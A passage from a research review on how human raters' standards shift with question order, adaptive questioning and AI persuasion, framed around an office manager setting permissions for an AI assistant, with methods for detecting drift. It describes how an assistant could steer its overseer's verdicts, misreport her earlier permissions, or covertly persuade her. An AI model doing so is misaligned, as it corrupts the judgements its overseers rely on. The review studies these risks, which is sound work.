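|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8 | 59.0 |

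When annotators answered both questions about each tweet, the order of the questions shifted the rate of hate speech labels by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report this shift as clearly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple comparison of two shares based on about 9,000 labels each gives a t of about 2, so the evidence is weaker than they report. The layout of the task mattered more than the order. Annotators found the least hate speech when they saw both labels on one screen, perhaps because some of them ticked one box and moved on.

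Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each design, using BERT, a language model often adapted to such tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on hateful tweets and on the rest, so that 0.5 is chance. It ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 across the five designs for hate speech, and from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the hate speech classifiers agreed with one another at 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.48 to 0.60 for the annotators' majority labels across designs. Training seems to have removed much of the difference between designs. Some of what remained would probably appear even between two batches of labels from a single design, but the study did not make that comparison. The classifiers also did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from the others, although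 one would expect them to if each had learned a distinct standard from its design.

### What the annotator saw just before

The order of the texts is closer to the manager's situation than the order of two questions about one text. In slides by Eckman and colleagues, annotators who started with less hateful tweets labelled 51% of a middle group as hate speech, while those who started with more hateful tweets labelled 33%. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of what happened when people judged Switch after Push. However, Eckman and colleagues call it only "some evidence". They list the structure of the questions and the answer options as the factors they varied, and they give no group sizes for the comparison, so the 18-point gap is more a reason to run an experiment than a reliable estimate.

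A later study by the same group, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), examined how labels change over a session. Beck's summary in *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025) reports that annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they labelled more statements, and that the effect was significant but small. Annotators could have raised their criterion, or they could have tired and found "no" the easier answer.

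Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured the influence of one label on the next in several existing datasets. None of them concerns harmful content, but the method would work for any series of verdicts. For scores on a continuous scale, the model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ + noise

Here Yₜ is the annotator's score for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is that annotator's score for the previous item, and Gₜ is an expert's score for the current item. If only the current item matters, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ indicates assimilation, while a negative one indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end. For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used the equivalent model for log-odds.

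They found effects in both directions. In one task, people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second they judged which of two events happened first. Among annotators who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. If such an annotator had a 50% chance of answering "yes" to an item after answering "no" to the previous one, that chance would fall to 46% in the first task and 36% in the second after a previous "yes".

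Scores for the quality of translations showed assimilation instead. The coefficient was only 0.03 among good annotators, and it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because people were still settling on a scale at the start. But translations seen after a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those seen after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 people reduced the gap only to 0.12, because everyone who worked on a batch saw it in the same order.

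Ratings of emotions in news headlines showed no clear effect. The small dataset may explain this, but Mathur and colleagues also point out that annotators gave six other ratings between one rating of, say, anger and the next. If those ratings in between are the reason, an assistant could weaken the influence of one query on another by separating them with unrelated questions.

Mathur and colleagues recognise that somebody could exploit these effects. In the translation data, an organiser who always placed one system's output after bad translations would lower that system's score. They suggest giving each annotator a separate random order, so that the effect of order becomes noise and averages out over enough people. This is good advice for a labelling company, but it helps an assistant with one manager much less, because she goes through the queries only once and nobody else's answers can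 cancel out the effect of the order she saw them in.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), four annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), each in a separate random order. In an interview, one annotator described what looks like a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect, so this is one person's impression. Because the annotators all saw different sequences, such an effect would appear in the data as disagreement between them.

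Two of the annotators rated 250 of the texts again about four months later. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. Gailit and colleagues had picked 220 of these texts because the original scores conflicted, and scores picked for that reason are likely to include unusually many that the annotators would not repeat. The correlations therefore may not mean that the two annotators' standards converged over time.

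The most direct experiment on the order of items used product reviews. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had 1,640 annotators score the sentiment of reviews from 1 to 5, across 17 treatments. Some treatments fixed the first two or three reviews. Annotators gave lower scores overall when these were very positive and higher scores when they were very negative.

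Toker and colleagues then tried to use the effect by training a model to predict from the first three reviews whether an annotator would make large errors on the next 15. The model was right only 61% of the time, but it yielded some rules for a good opening, such as not starting with an extreme review and making the second one very negative. Annotators then scored the 15 reviews in random order, either straight away or after three opening reviews. Their average error, beyond the minimum that whole-number scores make unavoidable, was 0.58 with no opening reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with three that followed the rules. The rules also reduced the error for hotel reviews, from 0.21 to 0.16.

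"Error" here means distance from the average score given by more than 100 other people. Three well-chosen cases therefore moved annotators closer to that average, and a designer might be able to move them towards a different target instead. A crowd's average doesn't define what the office manager ought to forbid, so whoever chose her opening cases would also be choosing the target.

Even so, Toker and colleagues selected their three reviews in advance and did not adjust them for individual annotators. In all of these studies of item order, the sequence was either fixed beforehand or random, and no learner used one label to decide which text to show next. The studies are evidence that labels depend on context, but they did not test whether a learner would find that dependence and use it to steer a judge.

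### Removing the inconsistent raters

A developer who worries about unstable labels might simply discard the annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues show that this can change what counts as harmful. They sort the labels used in RLHF into four types, each of which needs different treatment:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
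- A *constructed preference*, formed while answering, contains some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the way they ask.
- A *measurement artefact* reflects a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading, and the remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. Only this type is straightforwardly suitable for training.

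Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange twice and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

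These proportions describe only the contradictions, so they don't show that most labels in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a changed score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives no plausible basis for a preference, but they count a changed score for an answer about a controversial celebrity as a constructed preference. This is a reasonable guess about what the annotators were thinking, but the scores can't confirm it.

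Their other dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the manager's task, because its 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical wording. The second request mentioned maximising the reactor's power output, so this annotator may have taken it for an ordinary engineering question and missed the part about suppressing the automatic shutdown.

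The less consistent annotators were also more permissive. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not the symmetrical noise that averaging is supposed to remove.

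That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are better. An annotator who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and one whose ratings are all near the top of the scale has little room to contradict themselves. The link between consistency and strictness could therefore come partly from the scale, and filtering for consistency could favour people who condemn everything. Some majorities are also narrow, so removing the same number of annotators at random would flip a few verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve models trained on the labels.

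The analysis did not look at whether ratings drifted in one direction during a session, and most datasets lack the repeated items that would reveal such drift. A filter for inconsistency would treat drift as unreliability. If the manager forbade a case early on and allowed a similar one later because the questions had shifted her standard, she would look like a poor rater. She would look like a good one if the shift happened in the first few questions and her standard then stayed the same.

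### Choices that people didn't make

People may not keep track of which answer they gave. In experiments on *choice blindness*, psychologists secretly swap a person's choice for the option they rejected, then ask them why they chose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and, for ten of the pairs, explained their choice on a separate page. For four of those ten, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

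In 91% of the 200 swaps, the written explanation did not mention that anything was wrong. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

People noticed more than the figure suggests, because nine of the participants who raised no objection during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The answers in each pair also seem to have been close in quality, which makes it easier to lose track of which one was chosen. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were somewhat better at noticing swaps that involved their moral views, catching between a third and a half of them in an earlier experiment that Wu cites.

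A labelling company has no reason to swap anyone's choices, and it would normally store the original label, so 91% is not an error rate for training data. The finding matters more for a learner that reminds the judge of earlier verdicts. An assistant might tell the manager, wrongly, that she had already allowed it to share a client folder. If she doesn't notice the mistake, she may treat the false permission as a precedent. Wu cites studies in which swapped choices affected people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces, but did not test whether the swaps affected later choices between AI answers.

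Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter referred to the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Many could check the explanation they had just written. When Wu asked for a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models corrected the experimenter almost every time in both versions.

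Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time. An AI judge may therefore reverse its verdict as soon as someone objects, even when it has an accurate record of it. The fifteen models included older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and current frontier models could behave differently.

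In the last experiment, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs and used the pairs to train reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers usually check a reward model by how often it scores the preferred answer higher. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. The gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers showed the effect more clearly, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller of two models and about 33% for the larger. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, even though its scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers increased.

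The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in quality did little harm to the reward models, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference removed nearly all of what they had learned. An efficient learner asks mostly about close pairs like these, though context would change only some of the verdicts on them, and Wu reversed every one.

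## Tests of systems that ask the questions or supply the cases

In the labelling studies, no learner used a person's answer to choose what to show next. Only a few studies have had a system pick the questions or produce the cases, then examined whether and how people's standards changed. Their topics range from checks on software to the ethics of stealing bread, and none is very close to an office manager deciding what an assistant may delete.

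### Criteria that change during grading

The term *criteria drift* comes from Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer edits them, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with these grades. EvalGen is an adaptive learner, since it updates its estimates after every grade, then picks the next output to show.

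Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most graded outputs from an older model, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. Five practitioners changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

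These changes differ in kind. Someone who adds a criterion after an unforeseen failure has mainly learned what can go wrong, as the manager would if the assistant sent calendar invitations to former clients, which she had never thought to forbid. The proper-noun criterion looks more like drift, because it weakened as people saw more outputs that broke it, as adaptation-level theory would predict. But they may have decided that the strict version was impractical, or they may have meant "most" from the start and worded it badly. One participant twice gave a failing grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, and a learner would record those grades as ordinary verdicts.

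Shankar and colleagues had no comparison group, such as people who graded the same outputs in a different order or graded a random selection, so we can't tell whether EvalGen's choice of outputs contributed to the changes. A printed list might have had the same effect. Five out of nine is also compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 86%, and the participants had volunteered because the problem interested them. The study shows that experienced people can revise their criteria while grading, but not how often they do or how much of the revision a system causes.

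Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled in a longer session, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who rewrite a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes are common. Hoeffler and Ariely's students became more consistent over twelve choices, but they were choosing from a fixed set of microwave ovens.

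A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), separated the criteria people write before seeing any outputs from those they write afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each read three requests to a chatbot, for example for dietary advice on Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer to each. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

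They wrote about as many criteria after seeing the answers as before. Many of the later criteria corrected faults in the answers. For instance, a dietitian who saw an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added a rule against both. Other criteria were about features that the answers happened to have. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting beforehand, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. Experts, ordinary users and five language models given the same task all converged on features of the answers they saw. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people who revise their beliefs on the same evidence tend to move in the same direction.

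If the assistant's work supplies the examples, the manager's standard could start to resemble the assistant's habits. She might begin to require a summary email after every deletion because the assistant always sends one, and not think to require a backup because it never makes one. But the dietitians' corrections suggest that an experienced manager would notice some of what was missing.

Szymanski and colleagues varied the order of the requests and the answers, but they didn't ask anyone to revise their criteria without seeing answers. Participants might therefore have arrived at some of the later criteria even if they had seen no answers. Everyone also saw the same answers. If half of them had read answers without headings or bullet points, the experiment could have shown whether the answers caused the new interest in formatting.

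### A null result on questions from a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, checked directly whether questions from a language model change people's later judgements, and found no sign that they do. GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes, basing each question on their earlier answers. It either made up borderline cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Others instead wrote a paragraph describing their preferences.

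The three topics were which online articles people would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The bread topic is the closest to learning what is prohibited. One participant told GPT-4 that stealing from a large company to feed one's family was probably fine, but that stealing to get back at the company was not. After the interview or the paragraph, participants gave yes-or-no answers to a set of test items.

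Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's interviews had influenced people in the way Krueger and colleagues had studied, in which a learner makes people easier to predict. For each test item, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had questioned with the share among people who had written a paragraph. The two shares were close, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

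This result deserves more weight than the paper's brief treatment suggests. The participants were real people, the questions were adaptive, one of the topics was moral, and the test came after the questioning. Participants also rated how far the questions had raised issues they hadn't considered, and gave higher ratings for bread and email addresses than for articles. If pointing out new considerations were enough to shift most people's verdicts in one direction, this experiment had a fair chance of showing it.

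But it could only have detected a fairly large shift. On the bread topic, 91 people answered GPT-4's questions and 30 wrote a paragraph. With groups of this size, a difference on a test item that evenly divides people must be about 29 percentage points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected. In Devine and colleagues' ethics task, the share of younger adults who would refuse one proposal rose by 17 points. A shift of that size on one item would probably have gone undetected here.

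The plot covers many items, which makes a shift easier to detect if the verdicts all moved the same way. If each person judged ten items and their answers to different items correlated at 0.2 (both figures are assumptions), the smallest detectable shift in the average would be about 16 points. So the null result is decent evidence against a large, general shift towards strictness or leniency, but weak evidence against a small one.

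Comparing averages can also miss shifts in opposite directions. GPT-4 asked different people different questions, and if some people became stricter and others more lenient, the share of "yes" answers could stay the same. This is how adaptive questioning would lead two managers who began with the same half-formed standards to different ones. To detect such shifts, the researchers would have needed people's verdicts from before the interview, or a comparison of how widely verdicts varied in the two groups.

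People may also form a rule as they write a paragraph about when stealing bread is acceptable, so perhaps both groups' standards changed by similar amounts. While judging the test items, participants could look back at what they had said earlier. Li and colleagues told them not to follow it where it conflicted with their intuition, but couldn't check whether they obeyed.

Some people did depart from what they had written. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". On the bread topic, people who had written a paragraph rated how well it covered their preferences at 5.4 out of 7 before they saw the test items and 4.8 afterwards. A learner that asked the manager only for her rules would probably get an incomplete answer, which is a good reason to ask about cases despite the risk of influencing her.

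GPT-4 was told to ask the most informative question, and it had not been rewarded in training for getting a "yes" from these participants. The null result therefore applies to accidental influence, and a learner with an incentive to move the judge might have a larger effect. Simulated participants would be a poor substitute for real ones in testing this. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants, giving it instructions such as to follow Kant's ethics, the results roughly matched those from people on articles and email addresses but not on bread.

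### The experiment that nobody has run

As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to adaptive or fixed questioning about what is forbidden and then tested their standards on the same new cases. Li and colleagues had the groups for a rough version of this on the articles topic, where 30 people labelled randomly chosen articles and 92 answered GPT-4's adaptive questions. But when they checked for influence, they compared the second group only with the people who had written paragraphs.

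A proper version would need a larger sample, about 390 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift on a case that divides people evenly. It would also help to add a group whose members each answer the questions that the learner chose for someone in the adaptive group. They would see the same cases in the same order, but the cases would not depend on their own answers, so any difference between the two groups would come from the adaptation.

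*From Weights to Words* (2026) reports an experiment in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas while a system inferred their preferences. In one version, the system put its main inferences into words, and participants confirmed or removed each one. The experiment tested whether this feedback helps the system recover people's preferences and whether people endorse the result, but its data could also be used to study whether the questions shifted people's standards. Endorsement is weak evidence that the system found a standard people already had, since they might adopt a plausible description when they read it. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people readily explained choices they had not made.

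### The same rewards, different answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants to compare short stretches of behaviour in a driving game, and deliberately influenced their answers. The game shows how people's answers can change while their values stay the same. A car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the goal is five moves away. In stretch A, the car makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, scoring 0. In stretch B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins, scoring −3.

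The *partial return* model assumes that people add up the points, so they will prefer A. The *regret* model assumes that they compare each stretch with the best possible driving. From the starting point, the best available total is 45. A lowers it to 42, because it leaves the car eight moves from the goal, so its regret is 3. B keeps it at 45, so its regret is 0 and people will prefer B. The difference d between the two stretches is 3 in both models, and both convert it into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The partial return model therefore predicts that 95% of people will choose A, while the regret model predicts that 95% will choose B. A learner that assumes the wrong model will infer the wrong rewards from sensible answers.

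A third model, *change in expected return*, gives different results from regret when luck is involved. In another version of the game, a car that enters a tunnel comes out at a random exit, and one exit has a sheep on it, which carries a 50-point penalty. Regret depends on whether entering the tunnel was a good decision, while change in expected return depends on where the car ended up. The same distinction matters for prohibitions. Suppose the assistant emails a client list to an address it hasn't checked, and the address turns out to be correct. The manager might approve if asked how things turned out, but forbid it if asked whether the assistant should have done it.

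Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers into line with a chosen model, and found that calculated scores and training worked more reliably than rewording the question. In a follow-up experiment, however, people trained in one domain failed to conform to one of the models in another. The researchers suspect that the procedure had tired them out.

The researchers say they aim to change how people use their reward function, not the reward function itself. This is plausible in a game where the experimenters set the points, but it would be much harder to establish for the manager, who has no table of points. If a training course taught her to judge decisions instead of results, she might be applying her old values in a new way or she might have come to value caution more, and we could not tell which from her verdicts alone.

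People also adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work in which annotators who thought their answers would shape a learning system sometimes answered against their own judgement to teach it a desirable norm. A manager who knows the assistant generalises from her verdicts might forbid a harmless deletion to teach it to be careful.

### Covert and open persuasion

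None of these systems was meant to change anyone's mind about what is right. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

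The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on people outside a study.

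That reasoning is less reassuring for a system that asks permission. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, but the assistant raises the topic whenever it queries the manager, and she has to answer before it can continue. Voters have usually heard arguments about economic policy before, know roughly where their party stands and will hear more from other sources. A manager deciding whether an assistant may change its own backup schedule may have no earlier opinion and nobody to discuss it with. If people construct their preferences mainly in unfamiliar domains, as Hoeffler and Ariely argue, she should be easier to influence than a voter.

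But firm political opinions can't fully explain the small covert effect, because one open conversation moved people a long way on the same policy. It seems more likely that the covert chatbot's arguments were too rare or diluted. The chatbot also argued, whereas a learner may only choose cases. So the 1-point figure is a reason not to assume that hidden influence must be powerful, but it isn't an estimate of what a sequence of queries could do.

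Questions can persuade people without supplying arguments. Haaland, Roever and Roth (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 2,719 social media users about their habits. Some interviews gave unsolicited advice and information. Others used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer's questions prompt people to state their own reasons for change. All versions increased people's motivation to change, and the interviews that concentrated on reasons for changing had the largest effects. The effects lasted more than two weeks, and people said they had cut down their use. Many may already have wanted to cut down, so the questions could have strengthened an existing wish instead of creating one. Still, this study comes closest to showing that an AI system can persuade people by choosing what they talk about.

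*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that language models shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade them. The shifts were more complicated than if the models had simply agreed with everyone.

It is less clear how long such shifts last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of persuasive AI conversations fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Such decay would limit the effect on the manager's own opinions, but the assistant records her verdicts when she gives them. A rule it learned from a temporary shift would stay in force after her view had returned to normal, unless someone asked her again.

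Studies of moral judgement give more reason to expect lasting change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral events were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They discussed the events aloud with an AI and completed a follow-up about two weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) followed 124 people through three rounds of moral dilemmas. Everyone first judged the dilemmas alone, then some discussed all 20 with a model that had been given a moral outlook, and later everyone judged them alone again. Both designs include the early judgements that Li and colleagues lacked. But both studies showed the cases in random order, so any change came from the conversations and not from a system's choice of which case to show next.

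## Detecting drift with anchor items and counterbalanced orders

The office manager may give two different verdicts on the same case even if her standard hasn't moved. People often contradict themselves on moral questions even when nobody is influencing them, so a designer who wants to detect drift first has to know how much change to expect without it.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies (52 people analysed), participants departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about. On controversial pairs, the rate was around 10–18% across the two studies.

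These rates understate how often two answers from the same person would conflict. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give two different answers with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. The average probability is lower because some people almost never change their answer. The averages and spreads in the larger study imply that about a fifth of all pairs of answers to a controversial case would disagree.

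Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people gave conflicting verdicts on the same dilemma. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, then asked again 6–8 days later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Between the second round and a third round a week later, 12% of ratings crossed sides.

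Few of these reversals seem to have been reasoned changes of mind, since only about 19% came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. The odds of changing a verdict between the second and third rounds were nearly five times higher for people who had already changed it between the first two. People with no firm view would behave this way, whereas after a lasting change of standard the third verdict would usually match the second. Asking about a case three times is therefore more informative than asking twice.

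An efficient learner asks most of its questions where people's answers are noisiest. Boerstler and colleagues found that people were least consistent when they gave the two patients similar priority, and they note that these close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) accordingly recommends assessing how variable people's answers are before using adaptive questions. Suppose four of the assistant's seven halving queries are so close to the manager's criterion that she departs from her usual answer to each 14% of the time. The chance that at least one answer misleads the assistant is then about 45%, even if her standard never moves.

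Some inconsistency has a pattern. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people judged kidney cases in three to five sessions and changed their answers to repeated cases about 6–20% of the time. The more consistent half tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and the data fit both explanations.

### Counting changes in each direction

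An *anchor item* is a case that the learner repeats during questioning to see whether the verdict changes. The basic test compares the number of changes from "allowed" to "forbidden" with the number in the other direction. The two kinds of change are equally likely if a judge's chance of forbidding a case is the same on both occasions, but drift makes one kind more common.

Suppose 1,000 managers each judge one anchor early in the questioning and again at the end, and 150 of them change their verdict. Without drift, we would expect about 75 changes in each direction, with a standard deviation of √150/2, or about 6.1. The number in each direction would fall between 63 and 87 about 95% of the time. If 95 managers switch to "forbidden" and 55 switch to "allowed", the split is well outside that range, and chance would produce one at least this uneven only about once in 700 trials. The managers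 have become stricter, although the share who forbid their anchor has risen by only 4 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the 150 changes are independent, which they would not be if a few managers supplied many of them. Someone who is in a strict mood during the second session might switch to "forbidden" on several anchors at once. If each manager contributes m changes and the correlation between the directions of any two of them is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

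1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.3, so two changes by the same manager go in the same direction 65% of the time. If 50 managers contribute three changes each, the range widens to about 60 to 90, and a count of 95 is still evidence of drift. If 15 managers contribute ten each, the range is about 52 to 98, and a count of 95 could easily be due to chance.

Real changes in people's answers cluster, so an analyst who treats every answer as independent will find drift too often. In the larger kidney study, people's consistency on individual controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

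The problem is most serious for an assistant with only one manager. If all the early verdicts come from one morning and all the late ones from one afternoon, a passing mood could explain almost any split, and adding more anchors to the same two sessions would hardly help. The assistant would need many repetitions, spread over many days. Forty anchors with a 15% rate of change yield about six changes, and only a split of six to none would pass the usual test, because even five to one happens too often by chance. Asking about forty anchors twice also takes 80 verdicts, while the halving strategy was meant to need only seven.

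The severity of the anchors matters too. If the manager's criterion moves from 60 to 65, only her verdicts on cases between those points should change, so anchors at 10 and 90 would miss the shift. Anchors near 60 are more sensitive but noisier. A sensible set would include several closely spaced cases around the likely criterion, plus a few clear ones to check attention. Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives a transplant would shorten, and they discarded any session in which a participant gave such a patient the kidney. If the manager approves sending the payroll to a stranger, she has probably stopped reading, and a rise in her other approvals is poor evidence of a more lenient standard.

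An even split between stricter and more lenient changes doesn't rule out drift. If adaptive questions make half the managers stricter and the other half more lenient, the changes will cancel out. This can also happen within one manager. If she comes to care more about tidy folders and less about complete records, she will allow some deletions she used to forbid and forbid some clutter she used to allow. The designer could catch this by counting changes separately for each manager and each kind of request, though the counts quickly become small.

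### How testing agencies monitor their raters

Testing agencies have the same problem with the people who mark essays. If this year's raters are harsher than last year's, students will seem to have got worse. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the usual check, called trend scoring. Current raters mark a sample of old papers, which serve as anchors, and the agency compares the new scores with the original ones.

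How the agency picks those papers can create the appearance of drift. Suppose the manager has forbidden 100 borderline requests and allowed another 100, and is equally likely to allow or forbid each one every time she judges it. If the assistant repeats all 200, about 50 verdicts will change in each direction. If it instead repeats 90 that she forbade and 10 that she allowed, about 45 will change to "allowed" and 5 to "forbidden". She will seem to have become much more lenient even though her standard hasn't changed.

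Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, demonstrate this problem with essay scores. In their examples, raters who behave identically appear unchanged, more lenient or harsher depending only on how many papers the agency selected at each original score. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (2023) reports that even simple agreement rates are affected. The same effect may explain why, when Gailit and colleagues had Estonian texts rated again, ratings changed most for the texts with the largest original disagreements.

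Agencies often have a second rater mark some papers on the original occasion. Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to take only the papers that got a particular score from the first rater, and compare the second rater's scores with current raters' scores. If papers that first got a 4 averaged 3.6 from both the second rater and this year's raters, the apparent fall from 4 is not drift. In their simulations, this method produced few false positives and was good at detecting real drift, while the ordinary comparison of old and new scores was unreliable.

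An agency can get the second score from someone else, but the manager would have to give both verdicts herself, and she would probably remember the first. It would be simpler for the designer to choose her anchors before she judges anything.

Agencies also use *many-facet Rasch models*, which extend a basic model of examinees and test items to include other influences on a score, such as the rater (Eckes, 2009, *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*). In a simple version, the log-odds that an essay gets one score rather than the next one down equal the student's ability minus the task's difficulty, the rater's severity, and a constant for that step on the scale. To look for drift, analysts estimate a separate severity for each rater in each period. Some newer versions assume that a rater's severity changes little from one period to the next, which makes the estimates steadier when there are few scores.

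For the manager, the equivalent would be

log-odds of "forbidden" = sᵢ − cₜ

where sᵢ is the severity of case i and cₜ is her criterion in period t, both measured in units of log-odds. If a case lies exactly on her criterion, she forbids it half the time. If her criterion then rises by 0.5, she forbids it about 38% of the time.

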